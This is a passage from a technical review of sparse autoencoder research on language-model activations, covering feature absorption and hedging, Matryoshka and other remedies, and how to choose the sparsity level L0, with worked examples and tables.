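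Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs they trained on Llama 3.2 1B. The absorption rate rose as the SAEs became wider or sparser.

In SAEs with a higher L0, latents missed fewer words starting with their letter but fired on more words that didn't. Averaged over letters, the F1 score peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second, though some rare letters, such as Z, did best at the lowest L0. Changing the model's answer by switching off one letter's latent and switching on another's worked best at an L0 of 75 to 150. No single sparsity level was best, even for a task as narrow as naming first letters.

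The absorption rate has limits as a metric. Chanin and colleagues set its thresholds by inspecting examples. An added latent joins the group for a letter if it raises the F1 score by at least 0.03. An absorbing latent must have a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect must exceed the next largest by at least 1. They report that varying the effect threshold from 0.5 to 3 makes little difference. The metric also doesn't work past layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the position where it will answer, so changing the original word's activation has little effect. It probably undercounts absorption, since it ignores partial absorption and cases where several latents share the absorbed direction. Spelling is also an unusually clean hierarchy, because most concepts imply each other less strictly than a word implies its first letter.

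### Animals and birds in bits

Since every bird is an animal, "bird" can absorb "animal". Suppose that animals occur on 20 percent of inputs and birds on 5 percent. An ordinary SAE can keep a latent for each concept, or it can have one for birds and one for all other animals, which never fire together. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose a third option, in which the sender transmits "animal" first and transmits "bird" only if "animal" is active. With $A$ for "animal" and $B$ for "bird", this conditional code takes

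$$H(p_A) + p_A\,H(p_{B\mid A}) = 0.722 + 0.2 \times 0.811 = 0.884 \text{ bits}.$$

| Code | L0 | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|
| "Animal" and "bird", coded separately | 0.25 | 1.008 |
| "Other animal" and "bird", coded separately | 0.20 | 0.896 |
| "Animal", then "bird" only if "animal" is active | 0.25 | 0.884 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues print the L0 of the conditional code as $p_A + p_{B\mid A}$, which would be 0.45 here. But L0 counts active latents over all inputs, so the second term has to be the joint probability:

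$$L_0 = p_A + p_A\,p_{B\mid A} = 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25.$$

Their qualitative point stands. The conditional code has the shortest description, although its L0 is higher than that of the absorbed pair.

The middle row shows that minimizing description length can favor absorption. The five-step procedure from earlier adds up separate code lengths, which gives the absorbed pair a total 0.112 bits shorter than the true pair's. The absorbed pair also has the shorter total for any other parent that occurs on at most half of all inputs. Both dictionaries contain two directions, so including the dictionary's own description length doesn't change the comparison.

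The conditional code doesn't show that "animal" and "bird" are the right latents, either. The absorbed pair also takes 0.884 bits if the sender transmits "bird" first, and "other animal" only when there is no bird, because relabelling latents doesn't change the length of an ideal joint code. To select the hierarchy, a researcher must add a separate rule that a child latent may be active only when its parent is, which is sensible if concepts are nested.

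### Why changing the two numbers doesn't help

A different penalty weight might seem to make the true pair cheapest. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyse a model that helps to answer this. A family of concepts shares a parent direction $v$, and child $i$ adds its own perpendicular direction $r_i$ with strength $\alpha$. An input with $k$ children present is

$$x = k\,v + \alpha \sum_{i} r_i.$$

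The cost is the squared error plus $\lambda$ for each active latent.

| Latents used | Number active | Squared error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per child, each including $v$ | $k$ | $0$ | $\lambda k$ |
| The parent alone | $1$ | $\alpha^2 k$ | $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$ |
| The parent, plus one for each $r_i$ | $k+1$ | $0$ | $\lambda(k+1)$ |

Zhang and colleagues compare the first two codes and find that the parent alone becomes cheaper once

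$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

They use "absorption" for this disappearance of the children, while Chanin and colleagues use it for the code in the first row. An interpreter would want the code in the last row, which puts the general concept and the distinguishing details in separate latents. Its loss is always $\lambda$ higher than the first row's, so it is never the lowest. Minimizing the loss therefore gives latents that have absorbed the parent when $\lambda$ is low, and removes the details when $\lambda$ is high.

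Training doesn't always find the most efficient code. Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on this kind of data, and in 12 of 16 settings the SAEs switched between the first two codes roughly where the formula predicts. In the other four, each with 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the details.

*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) reports a larger exception. It cites a proof that, in the simplest case of two nested features, the best possible dictionary has one direction for the parent and one for the parent and child combined. This result is stronger than the proof by Chanin and colleagues, which compares only dictionaries along the path from $\delta = 0$ to $\delta = 1$. Plascencia's experiment placed 256 features in 64 dimensions and varied how many of them formed parent-child pairs. But none of 200 L1 SAEs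 learned such a combined direction, and neither did any of 3,300 more trained with a faster optimiser. None of them recovered all the true features either.

This is weak evidence that SAEs avoid absorption. An average input contained between 4 and 8 features, but the 200 SAEs used roughly 75 to 125 active latents to reconstruct just 64 numbers, so they had not found a sparse code. Training the best-performing group for twice as long made almost no difference. The experiment does show that proofs about the optimal dictionary can fail to predict what training produces, and that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs almost perfectly with hardly any of the true features.

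Adjusting L0 or dictionary size alone therefore doesn't reliably recover nested concepts, so a remedy has to change the objective or the architecture. The toy SAE had the right number of latents and still absorbed the parent. A larger dictionary adds child latents that can absorb the parent, while a smaller one leaves out some of the children. With any positive L1 weight, absorption lowers the training loss, and in Gemma 2 a higher L0 made letter latents less precise.

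### Matryoshka SAEs

The best-known remedy takes its name from Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train several dictionaries of different sizes at once, each containing all the smaller ones. On Gemma 2 2B, training worked as follows:

1. The encoder computes all 65,536 latents, and BatchTopK keeps the largest values.
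2. The decoder reconstructs the activation from the first 2,048 latents alone.
3. It then does the same with the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, and finally with all of them.
4. Training minimises the sum of the five squared errors, plus a small term that revives dead latents.

In symbols, with $\hat{x}_m$ for the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, the main part of the loss is

$$\sum_{m} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2.$$

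Suppose that "animal" is among the first 2,048 latents and "bird" comes later. If "animal" does not activate on birds, the smallest reconstruction lacks the animal direction on every bird, which increases its error. If we add one reconstruction that includes only the parent latent to the setup of the earlier proof, absorption adds $\delta^2$ to the error on an input with both features and reduces the L1 penalty by $\lambda\delta$. The loss is therefore lowest at $\delta = \lambda/2$ instead of $\delta = 1$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the child absorbs only 5 percent of the parent.

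This protection works only when the two latents are in different groups. If "animal" and "bird" are both among the first 2,048 latents, every reconstruction can use both, and absorption lowers the training loss as before. Researchers therefore have to choose the group sizes as well as L0 and the dictionary size. Bussmann and colleagues also tried choosing the group boundaries at random during training, but fixed groups scored slightly better on Gemma.

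In a toy model with a tree of 20 features, an ordinary SAE showed absorption, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the features almost exactly. The Matryoshka SAE had the correct dictionary size and a penalty that adjusted automatically to bring L0 towards its true value of 1.23, so this result doesn't show that nesting removes the need to choose a dictionary size and sparsity level.

On Gemma 2 2B, with 40 active latents on average, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It used one latent for each first letter instead of three. The drawbacks were modest, with variance explained falling from 72 to 70 percent and training taking about 50 percent longer. When the reconstructions were inserted into the model, its loss was similar for Matryoshka and ordinary SAEs, at least at higher L0. As the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents,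 Matryoshka SAEs held steady or improved on almost all tests, while other types often got worse. Choosing a dictionary size is therefore less risky with Matryoshka SAEs, although the tests still don't identify a correct size.

### Remedies from 2026

C²R, the method of Jin and colleagues, keeps the dictionary flat and adds a penalty. For each latent, it finds the one with the most similar decoder direction and penalises the size of both latents' values across a batch, more heavily when the directions are more similar. Size is measured as the square root of the summed squares, so the total is usually lower when one latent carries the shared part on every input.

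The penalty has its own minimum at a small amount of absorption. Let $P$ be the parent's total squared strength on inputs without the child, and $Q$ the total squared strength of what distinguishes the child. The penalty discourages absorption only when the child has taken over more than

$$\frac{1}{1+\sqrt{P/Q}}$$

of the parent. The median of $P/Q$ in their SAEs was about 82, which puts this point at 10 percent. Below it, the penalty pushes towards more absorption.

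Jin and colleagues compared four methods on Gemma 2 2B, averaging results over five training runs with 100 active latents. OrtSAE, an earlier method, penalises similar decoder directions regardless of how strongly the latents fire. The last column shows how well reconstructions preserve the model's predictions, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Absorption rate | Predictions preserved |
|---|---|---|
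| BatchTopK | 0.191 | 0.962 |
| OrtSAE | 0.082 | 0.962 |
| C²R | 0.066 | 0.963 |
| Matryoshka | 0.036 | 0.960 |

Jin and colleagues write that C²R had the lowest absorption here, but in their figures Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest, both in this comparison and on Llama 3 8B. C²R was lowest on Qwen3-8B. Its advantage is that it reduces absorption without the small loss of accuracy. C²R also requires someone to choose a setting, the weight of its penalty. Jin and colleagues used the largest weight that left reconstruction intact. Doubling it lowered absorption further but made reconstructions worse.

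*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds in the rule that the conditional code needs by assigning each child latent a parent and letting the child fire only when that parent fires. Training adds up reconstruction errors level by level, much as in a Matryoshka SAE, and periodically moves dead children to other parents. On GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations more accurately, but many more of their latents died. SAEs based on matching pursuit select latents one at a time to explain what is left of the activation. They reconstructed best of all but had more absorption than ordinary TopK SAEs, so lower error evidently doesn't have to come with less absorption.

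Latents that fire together don't necessarily form a hierarchy. Cao and colleagues describe a latent for words about time, such as "today" and "morning", that also fired whenever a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" did, but with low and apparently meaningless values. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's direction to resemble the child's concept, though some pairs in their trees still fail this test. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested training keeps early latents general but doesn't guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

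A dictionary that keeps its parent latents still needs a sparsity level, because the hierarchy doesn't determine the sparsity penalty $\lambda$. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, once nested training has fixed one latent on the parent direction, a latent for a child's details is worth using only if its squared strength, here $\alpha^2$, exceeds $\lambda$. The same rule applies to independent features.

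## The case for one correct sparsity level

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that lowering L0 changes the directions of the remaining latents as well as leaving out weaker features. Training mixes features together if an SAE can use fewer latents than there are features in a typical activation, and also, for a different reason, if it can use more. The only correct setting would then be the average number of features present in an activation, which they call the true L0. They conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

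### Mixed features in a narrow dictionary

The argument grew out of work on dictionaries with too few latents. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two features that had perpendicular directions and a strength of 1. Feature 1 occurred on 25 percent of inputs, and feature 2 occurred only on a fifth of those inputs. Ideally the latent would represent only feature 1, but its direction also included feature 2, about a quarter as strongly as feature 1. They call it feature hedging when an SAE mixes correlated features into one latent because it lacks the capacity to represent them separately.

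A short calculation gives almost the same figure. Let the latent point along $f_1 + c f_2$, scaled to length 1, and let its value on each input be the activation's projection onto that direction. The average squared error is

$$0.30 - \frac{0.25 + 0.10\,c + 0.05\,c^2}{1+c^2}.$$

At $c = 0$ the latent is correct and the error is 0.05, because the SAE misses feature 2 entirely. The error reaches its minimum of 0.038 at $c \approx 0.24$. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help, since the latent fires on the same inputs either way.

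Hedging can occur without a hierarchy. When feature 2 sometimes occurred without feature 1 but was more common with it, the SAE's single latent mixed the two features under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one. When feature 2 was less common with feature 1 than without it, the latent included a negative amount of feature 2, and raising the penalty didn't change this. An SAE with two latents recovered both features despite these correlations.

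Absorption, by contrast, comes from the sparsity penalty and gets worse as the dictionary widens. Changing the dictionary size to reduce one problem therefore risks worsening the other. Matryoshka SAEs have the same trade-off, because their inner dictionaries are narrow and so prone to hedging. On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues gave each inner reconstruction 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, which improved several test scores over both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs.

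They also looked for hedging in SAEs on Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continuing the training. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that now has its own latent, its direction should shift along the new latent's direction. In one experiment, they added a single latent, which fired on links to style sheets in HTML. The old latent that shifted most was one for the "rel" attribute used in those links. The shifts were much larger in narrow dictionaries, but they were larger than expected by chance even at 65,536 latents. Varying L0 from about 5 to 200 affected the shifts far less than varying width did. However, the test looks for mixing caused by missing latents, so it may not detect mixing caused by a low L0.

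### When too few latents can fire

*Sparse but Wrong* extends the idea to dictionaries that have a latent for every feature but can't use enough of them at once. The smallest experiment has five perpendicular features, each present on 40 percent of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. Feature 0 is positively correlated with the other four, which are otherwise unrelated. At an L0 of 2, a BatchTopK SAE recovered all five features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then set L0 to 1.8, which BatchTopK allows because its L0 is an average, and started training from the correct dictionary. Training moved the SAE away from that dictionary, and the latents for features 1 to 4 each took on some of feature 0. When the correlations were negative, these latents took on a negative amount of feature 0, and when there was no correlation, they took on none.

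Negative mixing could be widespread in language, where most topics make most other topics less likely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of Harry Potter. Steering the model by adding such a latent to an activation would also push against an unrelated concept, in a direction the model may never use.

They prove that the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error when L0 is too low. Take a TopK SAE with perpendicular features, and add a small amount $\varepsilon$ of feature $j$ to the latent for feature $i$. The addition helps on inputs where latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is present but its own latent misses the cut. Call this event $A$, and let $m_i$ and $m_j$ be the strengths of the features. The error then changes at the rate

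$$\left.\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[\,m_i m_j \mid A\,].$$

On all other inputs, the addition increases the error only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so a small enough amount of mixing always pays.

The proof doesn't fully explain the experiments. Both strengths are positive, so the formula always favours positive mixing, even between independent or negatively correlated features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso write that the direction reverses for negatively correlated features, but their formula doesn't imply this. The mismatch probably arises because the trained SAEs have a bias and the SAE in the proof doesn't. A decoder bias can supply the average of what the latents leave out. A latent then reduces the error further only if it corrects for the difference between what is missing when it fires and what is missing on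 average. This difference is positive for positively correlated features, negative for negatively correlated ones and about zero for independent ones, which matches the experiments.

A larger model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. SAEs with 50 latents gave three different results:

- With an L0 of 5, every latent was mixed, and the latents for common features were the worst.
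- With an L0 of 11, the SAE recovered the true features.
- With an L0 of 18, many latents were correct, but others were mixtures.

The last result arises because an SAE with spare latents can reconstruct the activations equally well in many ways, so the error doesn't distinguish the true features from the alternatives. Training can also undo the effects of too high an L0 more easily than those of too low an L0. An SAE whose L0 started at 20 and fell to 11 during training still recovered the features, but one whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many incorrect latents. This is a practical reason to err on the high side, at least early in training.

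### The correct dictionary loses the comparison

Researchers usually compare SAEs by plotting error against L0 and preferring the one with less error at the same L0. In a toy model, we can include a ground-truth SAE, whose encoder and decoder are set to the true features, and see how it ranks. The table also includes a result from *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a post about a similar model with 20 features.

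| True features | True L0 | L0 used | Error of the correct dictionary | Error of the trained dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 11 | 5 | 4.88 | 2.73 |

In both cases the trained dictionary has the lower error because it mixes features. A researcher whose new training method found the true features would therefore reject it based on the usual plot. This is the best-supported part of the case against treating L0 as a neutral choice. One counterexample is enough to show that two SAEs on the same plot may differ in their directions as well as in how many latents they use.

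These errors also bear on the missing knee in the curves for real networks. With 5 active latents, the correct dictionary leaves out 6 of the 11 features and has an error of about 0.81 per missing feature, compared with only 0.46 for the trained dictionary. If both errors fall to nearly zero at 11 active latents, the trained dictionary's curve bends there a little more than half as sharply as the correct dictionary's. Hedging therefore hides part of the knee, so a smooth curve is even weaker evidence against a definite number of active features than the earlier calculation suggested.

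### Finding the true L0 from the decoder

A real network offers no ground truth to compare with, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a score that needs only the SAE's decoder. If many latents have mixed in the same features, their directions should resemble each other more. The score is the average absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of decoder directions $d_i$:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{i<j} |\cos(d_i, d_j)|.$$

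If the true directions are perpendicular and two latents contain amounts $\gamma_i$ and $\gamma_j$ of a common extra feature, the cosine similarity between the latents is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$ instead of the zero that correct latents would have. In the 50-feature model, the score was lowest at the true L0 of 11. It was still roughly lowest there when the features had only 40 dimensions and had to overlap.

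For language models, they trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both, the score rose sharply at low L0, and the elbow just above the start of that rise was at about 200 active latents. They also trained sparse probes, which are classifiers that detect a known property of the text from only a few latents. Across more than 100 classification tasks, the probes did best at an L0 of about 200 as well. By this standard, many public SAEs are much too sparse, since L0s below 100 are common on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring SAEs.

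The agreement with probing is valuable because the probes use labels that play no part in the decoder score. It supports the practical advice to try higher values of L0, but it is less convincing as evidence that the score measures the true L0. On Llama the score has a clear minimum, but on layer 5 of Gemma it has a long, shallow region whose lowest point is not at the elbow. The toy experiments and the proof concern the minimum. Using the elbow instead makes the score match the probes on Gemma, but that choice is then based partly on the probes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the score mainly for ruling out values that are clearly wrong, especially low ones.

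A low score also doesn't show that the latents are correct. Random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular, so they would score low without representing anything. In Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions, their average absolute cosine similarity would be about 0.017. If real features form clusters with similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured, the correct dictionary would score worse than one whose directions were more spread out. The score therefore detects one kind of error, assuming the true features are nearly perpendicular.

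### Why JumpReLU SAEs settle near the true L0

In the 50-feature model, the L0 of JumpReLU SAEs stayed close to 11 over a wide range of penalty weights. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso attribute this stability to a version of JumpReLU training developed at Anthropic, in which the thresholds and the other weights adjust together.

The earlier rate-distortion calculation explains this behaviour. The toy model's features all have strengths close to 1 when present, so the error curve has a sharp corner at the true L0, and that L0 is optimal for nearly every penalty per active latent.

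Features with widely varying strengths would not produce such a plateau. When Bussmann and colleagues trained JumpReLU SAEs on GPT-2 Small, L0 doubled each time the sparsity weight roughly halved, with no plateau between 16 and 64 active latents. Their training method was different, and a plateau could still exist at a higher L0. But the toy result alone gives no reason to expect a JumpReLU SAE to find the true L0 of a language model.

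### What the toy models assume

The experiments generate activations from a list of features and a rule for when each is present, so a true L0 exists by construction. They show how an SAE behaves on such activations, but they can't show that a language model's activations arise in the same way. Critics of the claim can therefore accept every result above and still deny that a language model has a number corresponding to the 11.

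Even if features exist, the number of active ones may not be a useful measure. The true L0 counts a feature as present however weak it is, which is harmless when all strengths are near 1. Suppose an SAE leaves out the weakest fifth of each feature's occurrences, making its L0 a fifth too low. If every occurrence has a strength of 1, the SAE omits 20 percent of the feature's total strength, and other latents can reduce the resulting error by mixing in the feature. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the SAE omits only occurrences weaker than 0.2, which contribute 4 percent of the total. The pressure to mix features would then grow gradually as L0 fell, and an L0 slightly below the true value would do little harm.

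The correct L0 also depends on the size of the dictionary. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the model with 50 features. They expected these SAEs to represent the 25 most common features, of which 7.6 are present on average. The latents were cleanest and the decoder score was lowest near an L0 of 7.6, although the latents still mixed in some of the features that had no latent. A researcher therefore has to choose the dictionary size before looking for the correct L0. In the comments on *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, its author argues that even a network with infinitely many features should have only a limited number active on any input. If so, the correct L0 would level off as the dictionary grew, but SAEs of practical size could be far from that limit.

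### Disagreement on Gemma

If each layer had one correct L0 for a given dictionary size, different tests should give roughly the same value. In Gemma 2 2B, the values vary widely. Some of this evidence comes from the 2024 study of first letters by Chanin and colleagues.

| Test | Where in Gemma 2 2B | Best L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a word's first letter with its best latents | layers 0 to 12 | 25 to 50 |
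| Detecting a word's first letter with its best latents | layers 13 to 25 | 50 to 100 |
| Sparse probing with 16 latents, and the elbow in the decoder score | layer 12 | about 200 |
| Minimum of the decoder score for JumpReLU SAEs | layer 12 | 250 to 300 |

The SAEs differ in training and architecture, so the rows are not strictly comparable. The tasks differ too. When a single latent must identify words with a certain first letter, every false alarm counts against it, and false alarms become more common as L0 rises. A classifier that combines 16 latents can use some of them to correct for the errors of others. This could explain why probing favours a higher L0, but it also makes it harder to treat the peak in probing performance as an estimate of how many features are active. A defender of the true L0 could reply that spelling is a special case, since letter latents suffer from absorption,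 and that more than 100 probing tasks are better evidence than 26 letters. That reply supports an L0 of about 200 as a sensible default for this layer and dictionary size, but it leaves open whether the best L0 depends on the task.

An experiment at higher L0 raises a more basic difficulty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected activations from layer 12 onto the decoder directions of four BatchTopK SAEs and plotted the distribution of the values. Mixed latents should respond a little to many unrelated inputs, which would widen the peak around zero. The peak was wide at L0s of 10 and 2,000 and much narrower at 200. It was narrower still at 750, but a large group of projections also appeared with values above 10.

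They suspect that an L0 of 750 is too high for some latents and too low for others. BatchTopK applies one cutoff to all latents, although different features may need different ones. If this is right, even the correct average L0 may be wrong for many latents. For example, suppose one feature appears in 10 percent of inputs and another in 30 percent. An SAE whose two latents each fire on 20 percent of inputs has the correct L0 of 0.4, but neither latent fires at the correct rate. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold, which should help, and at high L0 it performed much better than BatchTopK on probing.

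### A larger synthetic test

The first toy models are so small that their results might not carry over to realistic dictionaries. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial activations with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are much more common than others, many occur together, and 10,880 belong to hierarchies. Each activation contains 34 features on average.

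They trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of features, at L0 values from 15 to 45. An L0 of about 25 suited most of them. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which uses the same data, also takes a JumpReLU SAE at this L0 as its standard example. The argument implies that the best L0 should be below 34, because an SAE with 4,096 latents can represent at most a quarter of the features, and fewer of those should be present.

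But the SAEs did not fully recover the features at any L0. The best ones, which were Matryoshka SAEs, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88 when the researchers used each latent to detect its closest true feature. Probes trained with labels on the same activations reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained the information needed to detect them. As L0 rose, latents missed fewer occurrences of their features but also fired more often when the features were absent, much as letter latents do in Gemma. Even though the data had a true L0, choosing L0 well was evidently not enough to make up for a narrow dictionary, overlapping directions and hierarchy.

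The benchmark also confirms on a larger scale that the dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error can be the wrong one. Matching pursuit SAEs explained the most variance but recovered features poorly. When the researchers represented the same features in fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more variance but recovered the features less well. Their more flexible encoder could exploit accidental overlaps between directions. Matryoshka SAEs explained relatively little variance but had the best latents.

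Another variation tested the assumption about strengths by letting the same feature be strong on one input and weak on another. F1 scores fell for every type of SAE, because a weak occurrence looks much like interference from other features. The true L0 is still a definite number, but it includes occurrences that an SAE can hardly distinguish from noise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that no one knows the right settings for imitating a language model, including the number of features and how strongly they correlate. The benchmark is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses in SAEs than for predicting an L0 for Gemma.

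### Letting the number vary

The true L0 is an average, and some activations presumably contain more features than others. Several methods therefore adjust the number of active latents for each input, and some of their designers hope to avoid choosing L0 altogether.

*AdaptiveK* (2025) uses a linear probe to estimate a text's complexity from its activation, then converts the estimate into a value of $k$, so more complex texts get more latents. This assumes that the probe's estimate tracks the number of features, and the conversion formula is itself a choice. *SoftSAE* (2026) learns the number of latents for each input together with the rest of the SAE, using a smooth approximation to TopK that gradient descent can adjust. This number rises with the complexity of images and text, which is sensible but would also happen if complex inputs were simply harder to reconstruct.

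Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, replace the usual encoder with an attention mechanism that gives every latent a score $z_i$. A function called sparsemax turns the scores into strengths:

$$p_i = \max(z_i - \tau,\,0), \qquad \text{with } \tau \text{ chosen so that } \sum_i p_i = 1.$$

If one score is far above the others, only that latent stays active, while many similar scores leave many latents active. On ImageNet images, an average of 24 latents stayed active. Wang and colleagues then trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with $k = 24$ and compared them with SAEs using the usual $k = 32$ on a food classification task. The SAEs with $k = 24$ did better in 8 of 10 comparisons, but they tested only two values, so the results can't show that 24 was the best choice.

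Sparsemax also builds in an assumption about sparsity by requiring the strengths to add up to 1. With scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.1, two latents are active. Multiplying all three scores by 10 leaves only one active, although their proportions are unchanged. Training sets the scale of the scores to reduce reconstruction error, so L0 depends on the reconstruction objective and the fixed sum as well as the content of the images.

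The post on the 20-feature model suggests training at two levels of sparsity, with a loss that is a weighted sum of the error with few active latents and the error with many. Permitting many latents removes the reason to hedge, and the error with few latents discourages the arbitrary mixtures that appear when L0 is too high. With a suitable weight, the SAE recovered all 20 features without being set to the true L0. However, an earlier weight had left clear hedging, and the researchers could tell which weight was better only because they knew the features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried adjusting L0 during training to minimise their decoder score. This worked well in toy models but needed a lot of tuning on language models, because the score is nearly flat around the supposed optimum.

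Methods that choose their own L0 can also end up far from common practice. *ClasSAE* (2026) compared several types of SAE, most of them set to about 380 active latents. Top-AFA, which selects its own number, used 1,184. It explained 99.1 percent of the variance, only half a percentage point more than a JumpReLU SAE with 383. Methods like Top-AFA add latents until the combined length of their contributions is close to the length of the activation. By Pythagoras's theorem, if features are perpendicular, their squared strengths add up to the activation's squared length, so a shortfall means that something is missing. But any set of perpendicular directions that fully reconstructs the activation passes the same test, whether or not those directions are the network's features.

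## Reconstruction against interpretability

In the toy models of the previous section, a trained dictionary could reconstruct activations better than the correct one by mixing features. Mencattini and colleagues study how general this conflict is by asking how far an SAE can reduce L0, squared error and polysemanticity at the same time. Their theory gives clear conditions under which mixing concepts is advantageous. They also use it to judge existing measures of interpretability, but that part of their argument fails.

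### Polysemanticity as a third budget

Let $v_1,\dots,v_n$ be the directions of the true concepts and $d_1,\dots,d_m$ the directions of the latents. The polysemanticity of the dictionary is

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(1-\max_{\ell}\cos^2(d_i,v_\ell)\Big).$$

A latent that points along a single concept contributes 0. If the concepts are perpendicular, an equal mixture of two contributes 0.5, and an equal mixture of ten contributes 0.9. The latent in the hedging experiment, which included feature 2 about a quarter as strongly as feature 1, contributes 0.06. The score measures only purity, so a dictionary gets a perfect 0 even if all its latents point along the same concept.

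The rate-distortion-polysemanticity function adds a budget for $P$ to the earlier frontier of L0 and error:

$$R^\star(D_0,P_0)=\min_\theta\{R(\theta): D(\theta)\le D_0,\; P(\theta)\le P_0\}.$$

Mencattini and colleagues prove that tightening $P_0$ can never lower the L0 needed for a given error, or the lowest error attainable at a given L0. The proof is that every SAE that meets the stricter budget also meets the looser one, so the minimum over the stricter set can't be smaller.

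The theorem needs no assumptions about the network, but it also uses nothing specific to polysemanticity. It would still hold if $P$ were the share of latents that fire on the word "the". It shows that adding a constraint never improves the best achievable efficiency, but not whether this constraint reduces it. If the most efficient SAE happens to be monosemantic, requiring monosemanticity does not reduce efficiency at all.

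To calculate the cost, Mencattini and colleagues add assumptions. The concepts are perpendicular, and each is either absent or present with a strength of 1. The SAE has no biases, and a latent includes each concept either fully or not at all. A monosemantic latent that fires correctly then removes exactly 1 from the squared error. If an input contains five concepts and three latents fire, the remaining error is 2. Averaged over inputs,

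$$D + R = \mathbb{E}[\text{number of active concepts}],$$

as long as latents fire only when their concept is present and no two represent the same one. This is the straight line with a sharp corner that equally strong features produced at the start. With varying strengths, a latent of strength $s$ removes $s^2$, and the identity fails.

A latent that mixes two concepts can do better than the identity allows, because it reduces the error by 2 while raising L0 by only 1.

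### Three concepts, two latents

Suppose there are three concepts, $i$, $j$ and $k$, but only two latents, which can both fire at once. One option is to use one latent for $j$ and the other for $k$. The alternative is to merge $i$ and $j$ into one latent, which fires when both are present, and keep the latent for $k$. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that exactly $i$ and $j$ are present, and similarly for the other sets.

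The pure pair makes an error of 1 whenever $i$ is present. The merged pair makes an error of 1 whenever exactly one of $i$ and $j$ is present. Their average errors are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{pure:}\quad & p_i+p_{ij}+p_{ik}+p_{ijk},\\
\text{merged:}\quad & p_i+p_j+p_{ik}+p_{jk}.
\end{aligned}$$

Merging therefore wins when

$$p_{ij}+p_{ijk} > p_j+p_{jk}.$$

With $p_{ij}=0.20$, $p_{ijk}=0.05$, $p_j=0.10$ and $p_{jk}=0.05$, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.15, so merging lowers the error by 0.10. The left side is the probability that $i$ and $j$ occur together, and the right side is the probability that $j$ occurs without $i$. Merging therefore lowers the error if $i$ is present in more than half of $j$'s occurrences, and here it is present in 62.5 percent of them.

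A tighter sparsity limit increases the advantage of merging. If only one latent can fire at a time, $p_{jk}$ drops out of the condition, and the advantage grows from 0.10 to 0.15.

The table completes the example with $p_i=0.05$, $p_k=0.25$ and $p_{ik}=0.05$, and adds dictionaries with more latents. The last column codes each latent separately, as in the earlier discussion of description length. It does not count the dictionary.

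| Latents | L0 | Squared error | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| $j$; $k$ | 0.80 | 0.35 | 1.94 |
| $i$ and $j$ together; $k$ | 0.65 | 0.25 | 1.78 |
| $i$; $j$; $k$ | 1.15 | 0 | 2.88 |
| one for each of the seven combinations | 0.75 | 0 | 3.15 |
| $i$ without $j$; $j$ without $i$; both; $k$ | 0.90 | 0 | 2.86 |

The merged pair has a lower L0 and a lower error than the pure pair. Adding latents doesn't remove the conflict, since seven combined latents reconstruct everything with an L0 of 0.75, compared with 1.15 for three pure ones. But the size of the penalty depends heavily on using L0 as the rate. The seven latents take more bits to encode than the three pure ones. The four latents in the last row still have a shorter code, but by only half a percent, and they add a direction to the dictionary.

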